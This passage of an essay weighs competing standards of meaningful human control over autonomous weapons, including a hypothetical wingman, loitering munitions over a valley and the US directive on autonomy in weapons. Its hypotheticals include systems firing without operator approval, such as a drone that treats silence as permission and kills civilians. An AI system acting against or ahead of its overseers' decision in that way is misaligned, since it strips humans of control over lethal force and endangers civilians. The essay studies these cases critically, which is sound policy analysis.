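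Heather Roff, who worked with Moyes on the concept from 2014, thinks most people have misread it. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she writes that meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules people set before, during and after a war, not about a person pulling the trigger. Her example is an autonomous combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses a missile, fires it and returns home. She says this could be completely permissible under the standard, or it might not be. Roff also recalls that Moyes privately called the idea a "political concept", meant to get states to the negotiating table. The phrase suited that purpose because it was easy to agree with.

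### Learning from weapons already in use

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed much stricter conditions. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reply that even a catapult crew could not have met these conditions, since they could not recall a stone and might not see where it landed. They start instead by asking what kind of control people have over weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and knows the target only from sensors and computers, yet few people would say that the pilot has no control. They do want to exclude a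 person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing why.

Horowitz and Scharre give three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. And the weapon must be properly designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively.

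The wingman can meet these conditions. The pilot consciously decided to give the order, and the decision was informed if the pilot knew that no civilian aircraft would be in the area and understood how the software recognises a fighter. If an airliner might have strayed in, the pilot knew too little to be sure the order was lawful. The unread notice hardly matters, because the conditions don't include a power to abort.

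It is hard to criticise accepted practice using a standard built on it. But the condition on testing and training is stricter than it looks. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have failed it, because their training left out most of what the tests had revealed. In a statement during the UN talks, the authors' think tank said the conditions describe how people control non-autonomous weapons, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control (CNAS, 2015). Applying the conditions to the wingman extends them beyond the cases they came from.

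Horowitz and Scharre also identify an underlying disagreement about why human control is needed. Some people see it as a means of obeying the existing law of war, so a wingman that could reliably operate within the law with less supervision would need less. Others see it as a separate duty, so a weapon without it would be illegal even if it never hit a civilian. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about control and mean different things by it.

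### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug still causes their actions, but the process behind those actions no longer responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this account to people and machines acting together, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

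They call the first one tracking. The system has to respond to the facts that matter morally and to the relevant reasons of the people behind it. To define "respond", they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a soldier relies on a system to tell whether children are at a target. It tracks their presence if both of these hold in a wide range of conditions:

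- If children were there, the system would report children.
- If no children were there, the system would not report any.

A good test score does not guarantee this. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires the system to act on the difference, so if children at the target give the soldier a reason to stop, the attack has to stop.

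Whether the wingman was under meaningful control, then, depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, such as whether it would have held its fire if an airliner had flown the same course at the same speed, or if a ceasefire had begun a minute before the shot. Someone could have sent word of the ceasefire over a working link, but if the link had been jammed, the wingman would have fired anyway unless its designers had planned for that. If the wingman would have responded correctly in such cases, it makes no difference whether the pilot looked at the display.

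The other condition is tracing, which requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. That person need not be the one at the controls when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect pilots to check before a flight whether their automated systems will let them do their duty. If an engineer or inspector hid a fault, responsibility traces to that person instead. A pilot who accepted a stop button knowing it would be useless in a dogfight shares the blame for the wingman's shot. The designers also share the blame because they put the notice on a display in front of someone evading a missile.

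Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are too inflexible for a complex battlefield. This conclusion, like Human Rights Watch's similar claim in 2012, is partly a forecast about technology.

Wood argues against the condition itself. A thermostat cannot respond to moral reasons. If a colleague visits whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous, it won't turn up the heating by itself, yet its owner clearly controls it and would be using it badly if they left it alone. Likewise, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and is using it criminally. This is a fair account of the ordinary word "control", but the shooter does not control who gets hit, which is the kind of control people worry about when a machine picks targets.

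### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), doubt that a single level of control can suit every weapon. They begin with three things a person should do: catch mistakes that the machine's safeguards miss, be answerable under criminal law if the attack is a war crime, and make sure that a moral agent, rather than an artefact, makes decisions about life and death.

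How much human control is enough to be meaningful depends on what the weapon attacks, where it attacks, and how it works. A scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey has five levels of control. At level 1, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2, a person chooses among targets that a program suggests, and at level 3, a person only approves the program's choice. The human is on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5.

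Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules. Approval (level 3) could be enough for targets people had already chosen during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. A veto (level 4) could be enough only for defences against objects such as incoming missiles. Level 5 would be ruled out unless the limits on time and space were so tight that a human was effectively choosing the target. The case for more control would be stronger for weapons that loiter, learn or work in a swarm, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

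The wingman fails because it shot at an aircraft with a person inside, which requires more than a veto. A version that waited for the pilot's approval might be acceptable over open ocean if states had agreed to the exception, but over a busy coast the pilot would have to pick the target. A standard that did not distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop control could not express this scheme, because the scheme depends on the difference between approving an attack and vetoing one.

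Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Britain's Brimstone missile as a precedent. The missile can search for targets inside a box that an operator marks on the map. An early version could work only this way, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser. The air force demanded more human control for its own reasons, without a treaty. The scheme's weakness is that states would have to agree on each exception, and a state that wanted a level 4 wingman would have little reason to accept the default in the meantime.

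### Judgment, mindfulness and a baseline test

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It told the UN in 2024 that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The United States holds that no fixed level of judgment suits every context, that a computer may do some tasks better than a person, and that machines should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The wingman would probably meet this standard if it had done well in tests and the pilot's order was sensible.

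Roff argued in 2016 that the American phrase about human judgment and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing. American lawyers also hold that legal duties fall on people rather than weapons, and American doctrine already requires commanders to ensure that forces carry out authorised orders and prevent unauthorised use. DiNapoli agrees, and asks how a machine could carry out a commander's intention if the commander did not control it. The two phrases can still differ in practice. A pilot can exercise excellent judgment when sending out an uncrewed wingman and have no control over it once the link is jammed. That may satisfy a requirement for judgment, but not one for control during the attack.

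Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, finds the term "meaningful" too vague, and too passive because a force can install a kill switch that nobody ever touches. He proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting the decision. A weapon's interface could require the user to check another source for civilians near the target before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had paid attention or trusted the machine uncritically.

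A pilot dodging a missile is distracted, so the wingman fails the test. It might pass if the notice went to an officer on the ground with nothing else to watch. Very fast weapons are a harder case. Holland Michel writes that "It is impossible to rush a mindful act", which would rule out a mindful veto of a Phalanx gun. The crew could only be mindful earlier, when switching it on. Paying attention also does not make up for missing information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have been paying close attention, but it still knew too little about what else was in the sky.

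DiNapoli's own test is the simplest, and holds that human control is generally meaningful if a person can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the other child's hand.

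Years of testing against airliners, fighters and decoys could therefore justify loose supervision of the wingman, while a new software version might need approval for every shot. But nobody knows how many hours of simulation can replace one look by a pilot, and the test gives no way to work it out. The test also counts late correction as control. In DiNapoli's example, a woman overseeing a swarm of drones has control if she learns that some of them acted against her intent and can adjust the rest, although that comes too late for anyone the first drones hit.

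| Standard | Does the wingman pass? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's 2013 requirements | Only if the patrol order started the attack | The meaning of "individual attack" |
| Informed decision with a tested weapon | Yes, if the area had no civilian aircraft | What the pilot knew when giving the order |
| Tracking and tracing | Only if it would have spared an airliner | How it behaves when circumstances change |
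| Control that varies with the weapon | No | There was a person in the target, and silence allowed the shot |
| Appropriate human judgment | Probably | The order, the training and the tests |
| Mindful control | No | The pilot was distracted |
| Ability to understand and shape outcomes | Possibly | How much testing came before |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The standards the wingman can pass mostly concern what people did before it took off or when the pilot gave the order, while the ones it fails concern what the pilot was doing when the wingman fired.

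### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Masoud Zamani, the law lecturer who wrote the Lieber Institute article, thinks meaningful human control is not yet a clear or enforceable standard. It is not a recognised military term. Article 36's original paper used it both as something Britain should ensure in every attack and as a test for which weapons Britain should never develop. Zamani thinks the idea works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a rule for soldiers in combat. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) also describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

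DiNapoli answers that law is full of vague standards. The law of war requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions", and courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. States and courts work out what such words mean as cases arise, and a flexible standard can keep up with new technology when a detailed rule cannot.

The comparison with negligence is imperfect because judges worked out what "reasonable" means over many cases, with evidence from both sides and published reasons. Attacks in war rarely reach a court, and the attacker usually holds the evidence, as the Pentagon does for the Minab school strike. If practice is to define "meaningful", most of that practice will come from the armed forces that own the weapons, and much of it will be secret.

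The phrase "meaningful human control" has helped diplomats because it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that lets states with different positions discuss the same thing. Enforcing it requires a definition based on facts that an investigator can check. For example, a rule might require an approver to open an image of the target taken in the past 30 days. An officer could follow that rule and still decide badly, but nobody would have to argue about whether the officer had followed it. The 30-day limit is arbitrary and would be too long for a moving truck, which is a reason to write different rules for different weapons and targets.

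### A ban in disguise

Wood has the opposite worry, that some versions of the standard are all too clear. If a person must take part in every attack, a weapon that works without supervision can never comply, however well it performs, so the standard is "a ban in disguise". The aim is sometimes explicit, as when Human Rights Watch says that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful control. Wood adds that the standard would also rule out missile defences that few people object to, and perhaps older weapons that split into several warheads with separate targets.

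Wood would let people exercise control in advance, through the limits they set on where, when and at what a weapon may fire. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. Suppose a soldier knows that an anti-tank weapon can mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and so sends it into a valley at night, when the farmers are at home. The weapon is carrying out the soldier's decision. An officer who accepts a target because the software seems more reliable than their own judgment has handed the decision over, even if the officer presses the button.

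This reverses the usual ranking, since a weapon with nobody in or on the loop can be under meaningful control, while a decision-support system with an officer approving every target may not be. It fits the reports about Lavender well. The difficulty is that if the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer, Wood still counts it as under control, because the soldier knew the risk and accepted it. On that reading almost any well-informed launch passes, and protecting the farmer is left entirely to other rules, such as distinction and precautions. Wood accepts that those rules may forbid particular uses, and doubts that anyone should deploy weapons that go on learning in the field.

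Requiring approval would also make the wingman much less useful. Jamming would stop it from firing, and a pilot in a dogfight would have to make the wingman's decisions as well as their own. These military disadvantages do not show that the requirement is mistaken, because, as DiNapoli observes, the ban on chemical weapons and the duty to treat prisoners humanely have disadvantages too.

### Why keep an unreliable human?

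People misread the Aegis displays on the Vincennes, and people attacked a convoy of civilians in Uruzgan. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that because machines feel no fear or anger, they might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. DiNapoli, who wants human control, concedes that software could come to weigh distinction and proportionality faster and more accurately than people.

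A person can be a useful check on software without having better judgment overall. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a machine may beat people on average and still make mistakes that anyone would spot, such as an image classifier taking a school bus for an ostrich. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks and four are wrong. A reviewer rejects three of the four, but also rejects eight good ones. The reviewer has made nine mistakes to the software's four, yet only one wrongful attack goes ahead. A reviewer who can only approve or reject proposals cannot add wrongful attacks to the list. However, the eight good attacks are not carried out, and some of the targets they would have hit may go on to kill people on the reviewer's own side. The benefit disappears if the person and the software make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same old database.

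In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment by describing his own failure. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his sight.

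Ramos thinks that software comparing the different reports might have detected a contradiction and changed the outcome, but he would still not let it decide. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks a soldier can work out which from the context, while a computer only compares patterns. He limits this argument to close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less they could misread, so his argument mostly doesn't apply to the wingman.

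The firefight is awkward evidence for his conclusion, because human judgment failed even though the platoon had experienced men, good equipment and several sources that agreed. Nothing in the story suggests that a machine would have done worse. His claim that more data and computing power won't close the gap is another forecast. The story is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision had been his. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could say the same, but it would mean much less if the officer had no idea what the weapon was likely to do. The tracing condition addresses this problem.

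DiNapoli argues for keeping people involved because they can show more restraint than the law requires. He imagines an autonomous drone following a group of fighters through a crowded city. They turn into a quieter street, and the drone fires, killing them and several civilians. The attack may be lawful, since the drone waited for the crowd to thin and the deaths may not be excessive. But there was a clearing with no civilians one block further on, and a person might have waited. A programmer could prevent this outcome by instructing the drone to wait for the clearing, and a tired human pilot might have fired just as early. The example is more persuasive for situations that nobody foresaw, because the drone would have no instruction to wait and only a person watching could decide to.

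## Can limits set before an attack replace a decision during it?

A crew that switches a Phalanx to automatic fire decides beforehand what the gun may shoot at and when. Some officers and lawyers want the same kind of control over weapons that attack trucks, radars and artillery. People would make their decisions before the attack, in case there is no time to judge each target or jamming cuts the link to the weapon. Engineers would test the weapon and lawyers would review it. A commander would then decide whether to deploy it and set limits on what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

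*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds growing agreement that people can exercise judgment before deployment. States negotiate text on autonomous weapons in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts. In April 2026, according to JURIST, its chair summarised control as confining the weapon to a defined perimeter, preventing it from significantly changing its own mission, anticipating its effects and being able to deactivate it in time. Of these, only deactivation clearly requires someone to act after launch.

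### What a commander can limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out such limits in detail. The report, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings, and human supervision.

The most important control on the weapon is the type of target. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature and stays military. A house is a lawful target only while the enemy is using it, so a commander's information about it can go out of date in minutes. A soldier's status can change even faster, because the law protects soldiers as soon as they surrender. The commander can also restrict the area, the time and the number of munitions. A navy can control the surroundings by declaring a zone closed to civilian ships, and an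 army can use fences and warning signs.

Landmines show how limits set before an attack can fail. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but mines went on killing civilians, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban the anti-personnel kind. A mine is strictly limited in area because it does not move, but an ordinary mine has no time limit and still works after the fence has fallen and the war has ended.

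Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for human control while the weapon is in use. They think a person has to supervise it in all but the most static and predictable settings. They also recognise that an enemy may jam the communications link, and that the other limits must then be stricter. Near a front line, supervision is most necessary because people and vehicles move constantly, but it is also least dependable because jamming is common. A commander who accepts both points has good reason not to send an unsupervised weapon into a busy valley.

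Supervision also takes many people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research the SIPRI report cites, proposed one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. By that rule, ten drones with one warhead each would need 21 people, and an army that could spare that many would have much less reason to want autonomy.

### A loitering munition over a valley

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander sends a group of them over a valley to destroy rocket launchers, with no link back to an operator. Farm trucks carrying pipes use the same roads, and the software sometimes mistakes one for a launcher. The number of mistaken attacks to expect is:

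**wrongful attacks = area × look-alike civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × hours × misidentification rate**

The numbers here are illustrative. If the munitions search 25 square kilometres for half an hour, and 0.4 look-alikes appear per square kilometre per hour, they will come across five look-alikes. If the software misidentifies 2 percent of them, the commander should expect one wrongful attack in every ten such missions. If the munitions search 100 square kilometres for four hours, they will come across 160 look-alikes and wrongly attack an average of 3.2 per mission.

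| Mission | Wrongful attacks at 2% misidentification | At 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 square km for half an hour | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 square km for four hours | 3.2 | 12.8 |

The area is four times as large and the time eight times as long, so the expected harm is 32 times as great, though the software is the same.

These figures assume enough munitions to attack everything the software flags. A commander who sends only one munition can cause at most one wrongful attack. But on the longer mission, the software has about a 96 percent chance of misidentifying at least one truck, so the munition will probably hit a farmer unless it finds a real launcher first.

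The munitions also find fewer launchers when they search a smaller area for a shorter time. Suppose there is one launcher for every ten look-alikes, and the software recognises 90 percent of launchers. The short mission then destroys 0.45 launchers on average and the long one 14.4. Both missions destroy 4.5 launchers for each wrongful attack. Limits on area and time cap the total harm, but they don't improve this ratio unless the commander chooses a place or an hour with fewer farm trucks.

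The commander controls the area and the time but can only estimate the other two numbers. Dust, decoys or a new kind of truck could raise the misidentification rate from 2 to 8 percent, which would quadruple the wrongful attacks on either mission. To get back to 0.1 wrongful attacks on the short mission, the commander would have to shorten it from 30 minutes to seven and a half. But the commander would first need to know that the rate had changed, and with no link to the munitions, nobody can see what they are hitting.

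### Drawing the limits on a map

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a way to apply limits like these. He calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" because it depends on a working communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention, all of which the war in Ukraine has undermined.

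Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each one, and set how much autonomy a weapon may have there and when that permission expires. Engineers would certify what each weapon can do reliably. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, commanders might let a munition certified to recognise launchers attack by itself between 2:00 and 2:30. In a cell with a hospital, a person would have to choose the targets unless the weapon had a higher rating.

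The munition carries the map, so jamming doesn't erase the limits. It has its own clock and switches to its most restrictive mode when the time runs out. It can also estimate its position from its movements, but that estimate drifts, and Carey would bar a weapon from operating autonomously in a cell if its position error was too large. Even a small error matters. If the munition may be 500 metres off, a box five kilometres on a side is in effect six kilometres on a side, which increases its area from 25 to 36 square kilometres.

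Armed forces already use "kill boxes", areas on a grid that a commander opens to fire for a set time. Carey's scheme would assign each box a level of autonomy and record who set that level, when, and for how long. By contrast, months after the Minab school strike, it was still unclear who had approved the target.

The weakness of setting limits in advance is that "no civilians" is a prediction. If a bus drives into the cell at 2:10, the munition's map still shows the cell as empty. Carey accepts that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves is "the real work". He is less convincing when he writes that a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions is worse than none. He is thinking of operators who approve targets in seconds and merely sign off on the machine's choice. But a drone that needs approval does not attack when jamming cuts its link, so the approval requirement still protects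 the farmer.

### Embedded human judgment

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, thinks debates about control focus too much on the operator. In an article for the Modern War Institute, she imagines an AI-enabled Reaper drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. Its operators are still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left it fires by itself, killing six noncombatants. People would ask whether the operator had meaningful control, but Trabucco would also ask about the designers and about the planner who allowed the drone to strike in remote areas.

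One of those earlier decisions was to let the drone treat silence as permission. Whoever made it presumably had weeks to think, while the operator had seconds. This supports Trabucco's view that much of the control lies in earlier choices. But the same example supports keeping the human in the loop, since the six people would have lived if the drone had needed an answer before attacking.

Trabucco's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published in Just Security, describes control as a chain of judgments by three groups. Designers choose the training data and what the operator sees on the screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and where, when and against what. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary. In some ways they have the least control of the three. Small design choices matter because an operator may react differently to "95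 percent likely to be an enemy" than to "a one in twenty chance of killing civilians".

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also emphasises the chain of decisions before deployment and finds it paradoxical to build an autonomous weapon and then limit its autonomy to meet requirements for human control. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a munition confined to 25 square kilometres still searches that area without a pilot.

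Spreading control over many people makes it easier for each to avoid blame. In the valley, an engineer measured the misidentification rate, an intelligence officer estimated the traffic and a commander set the area and time. If three farmers die, the engineer, the officer and the commander can each say that their own part was reasonable. Boulanin and colleagues warn that sharing out decisions may dilute moral responsibility. One remedy is to require the commander to know what the engineer's and officer's figures are based on. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* likewise bases control on knowledge of the weapon and the situation, which then informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Trabucco doubts that commanders will ever know everything they need, because testing cannot predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts.

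### Can a commander take precautions in advance?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets specific duties under the principle of precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

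Whether a commander can do all this before launch depends partly on when the attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because the weapon then endangers anything in the area that fits its description of a target. The ICRC took the same view in 2026. It wants the user to assess, at activation, whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. On the longer mission over the valley, the user would have to judge 160 farm trucks that have not yet appeared. Because such judgments are so difficult, the ICRC also calls for strict limits on targets, area and time.

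Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at activation. The duty applies to the particular object under attack. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that doesn't show that the thing on the road is a launcher, and at activation there is no particular thing to check. Sari divides verification into four tasks:

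- gathering information
- judging how reliable it is
- deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object
- confirming that this is the object

The commander can decide in advance which kinds of object are lawful targets. The weapon has to do at least some of the rest.

How much this matters depends on the weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to a set area, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of enemy air defence radars. It dives at a matching radar, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The signal it detects is also what defines the lawful target, so identifying the target requires little interpretation.

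Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. The manufacturer says the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that instead searches an area for air defence vehicles and artillery and chooses among those it finds. It would rely on learned visual features that usually go with such vehicles, and a truck full of pipes may share some of them.

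Sari argues that if a machine may never make a legal assessment, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion. Sari would instead drop the rule against machine assessments, because Article 57 places the duty on people but does not forbid them to use a machine to carry it out. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also argues against a blanket ban, and holds that the law limits when, where and how armed forces may use these weapons.

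The ICRC's approach works better in some places than Sari's argument suggests. If a navy has closed an area of sea and knows that only enemy warships are in it, it has checked every possible target by checking the area. In the valley, the commander's limits leave launchers and farm trucks mixed together, so the software has to tell them apart. The more precisely the limits pick out the target, the stronger the case that the commander has verified it beforehand.

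Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, because the expected harm depends on which launcher the munition finds and what is next to it. Sari sees three options. The weapon could send its data to a person, which is slow and needs a communications link. The software could weigh the harm without a person, but there is wide agreement that it cannot yet do this. Or the weapon could abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option fits best with limits set in advance, but it makes the weapon much less useful, and an enemy could protect a launcher by parking it beside a house.

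The duty to cancel an attack also creates a problem when the commander can't reach the munition. Suppose a second drone shows the commander a school bus stopping next to a launcher. The attack should now stop, but the commander has no way to stop it. Nobody considers artillery unlawful because gunners can't recall a shell, but this munition may circle for four hours rather than a minute, and the commander chose to launch it without a way to call it back. Boulanin and colleagues think users must be able to intervene wherever there is a clear risk that events will make the plan outdated. The Harpy breaks off its attack when a radar goes silent, which substitutes for intervention but covers only one change that its designers foresaw.

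### Nobody judges the particular case

Many people would object even if the munition never hit a farmer. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told diplomats in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. He said, "They become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The machine applies a description that someone wrote earlier, and nobody considers during the attack whether this particular person has to die.

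Part of the objection is about mercy, which DiNapoli also gives as a reason to keep people involved. A soldier may hold fire because the enemy looks like a frightened boy, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that an unsupervised weapon removes this discretion. The strictest version of this view requires a person to think through every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except those that shoot down missiles, rockets or drones.

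The usual reply is that results matter more, so if a munition with strict limits kills fewer civilians than tired soldiers would, its victims' dignity is a poor reason to prefer the soldiers. Defenders can also say that soldiers have never judged every person they kill individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender did not judge each case in any sense that Heyns would have recognised.

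The comparison with artillery is only partly right, because the gunner chose the trench and the moment. A commander who sends munitions over 100 square kilometres for four hours does not choose the place or time of each attack. Limits of 25 square kilometres and half an hour bring the decision closer to the gunner's, so they partly answer the moral objection as well as reducing mistakes. They do little to protect the driver of a real launcher who has climbed out and raised his hands. The objection is strongest for weapons that target people and barely applies to a gun that shoots at missiles.

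### When the software changes after approval

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can examine a rifle once, because it will work in much the same way ten years later. A loitering munition may get new software every few weeks, and a version that recognises one more type of launcher may also be worse at recognising farm trucks.

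*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an update, retraining or learning in the field can leave a force using a different system from the one its lawyers reviewed, and that the duty to review should then apply again. Trabucco would review "substantially altered" systems, but someone must decide which alterations are substantial. To do that, the reviewer needs to know how the weapon's behaviour has changed. The size of the update is a poor guide, since changing a few lines of code could quadruple the misidentification rate, while a complete redesign of the menus might not affect it.

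In practice, an update may never reach a reviewer. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of how the Pentagon buys software, warns that a programme team may treat an important change to an AI model as an ordinary software update and skip the stricter checks, which it calls "procedural flattening". The mistake is easy to make because both arrive as files to install.

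Medical device regulators face a similar problem. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a possible solution that the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2023. A manufacturer gets approval for a plan that states in advance how its software may change. It can then retrain the software without seeking approval again, as long as it follows the plan and the device still meets set standards of safety and effectiveness.

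An armed force could do the same for the munition. The plan might allow retraining if the new version still misidentifies no more than 2 percent of farm trucks, but require a full legal review before the weapon attacks a new type of target. For testers to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 2 percent, the software would have to classify about 150 look-alike trucks without a mistake. They would have to repeat the test at night, in dust and in snow, and run all of these tests again after each update.

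Doctors also often find out later whether a patient had the disease, so they can tell when the software is getting worse. After a strike behind enemy lines, an army may never learn whether the burnt vehicle was a launcher. An enemy who learns how the munition recognises launchers will also try to make them look like something else, a problem hospitals don't have with diseases.

If the enemy in the valley starts covering launchers with the same tarpaulins that farmers use, engineers may retrain the software to attack covered trucks, and the misidentification rate could reach 8 percent within weeks. The limits on the commander's map would still be 25 square kilometres and half an hour, but the expected number of wrongful attacks would have risen from 0.1 to 0.4. An operator approving each target might notice the tarpaulins and ask for a closer look. Without an operator, the munitions will keep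 attacking under the old limits until somebody repeats the tests and changes the rules.

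## What do national rules require of the human?

American policy allows a commander to send unsupervised munitions over that valley, provided that senior officials have approved the weapon. The Pentagon's main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, has never required a human in the loop for every attack, although many people believe, as Colonel Pelini's 2021 remark suggested, that the United States does require one.

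### The American directive

The 2023 version of the directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers. Sayler says the standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

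The required judgment over the valley could therefore be the commander's decision to launch, made with some knowledge of the farm traffic and the misidentification rate, without anyone having to look at a particular truck. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of targets that a person must examine. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) suggests that a defence against drones may need less human input during the fighting than a loitering munition in a city.

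Commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override an operator-supervised weapon, but the directive also provides a way to approve weapons that nobody can stop once they are active. The same article therefore overstates the requirement when it says that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon.

The directive requires more than a sensible launch order. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. The people who authorise and operate it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

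Under another rule, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lose their communications link may attack only targets an operator had already selected. A drone that flies on to the tank its pilot marked obeys this rule. If it were designed to look for a different tank after losing contact, it would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior approval.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Officials review an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before a force uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review if there is an urgent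 military need.

Several kinds of weapon skip the review without a waiver.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship from missiles | No | It is a local defence against a time-critical or saturation attack |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed vessel from drones | No | It protects a deployed uncrewed craft |
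| Automatic jammer used against radars | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment |
| Supervised gun that can select people as targets | Yes | The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only equipment |
| Munition that searches a valley for launchers | Yes | It is autonomous and is not a local defence |

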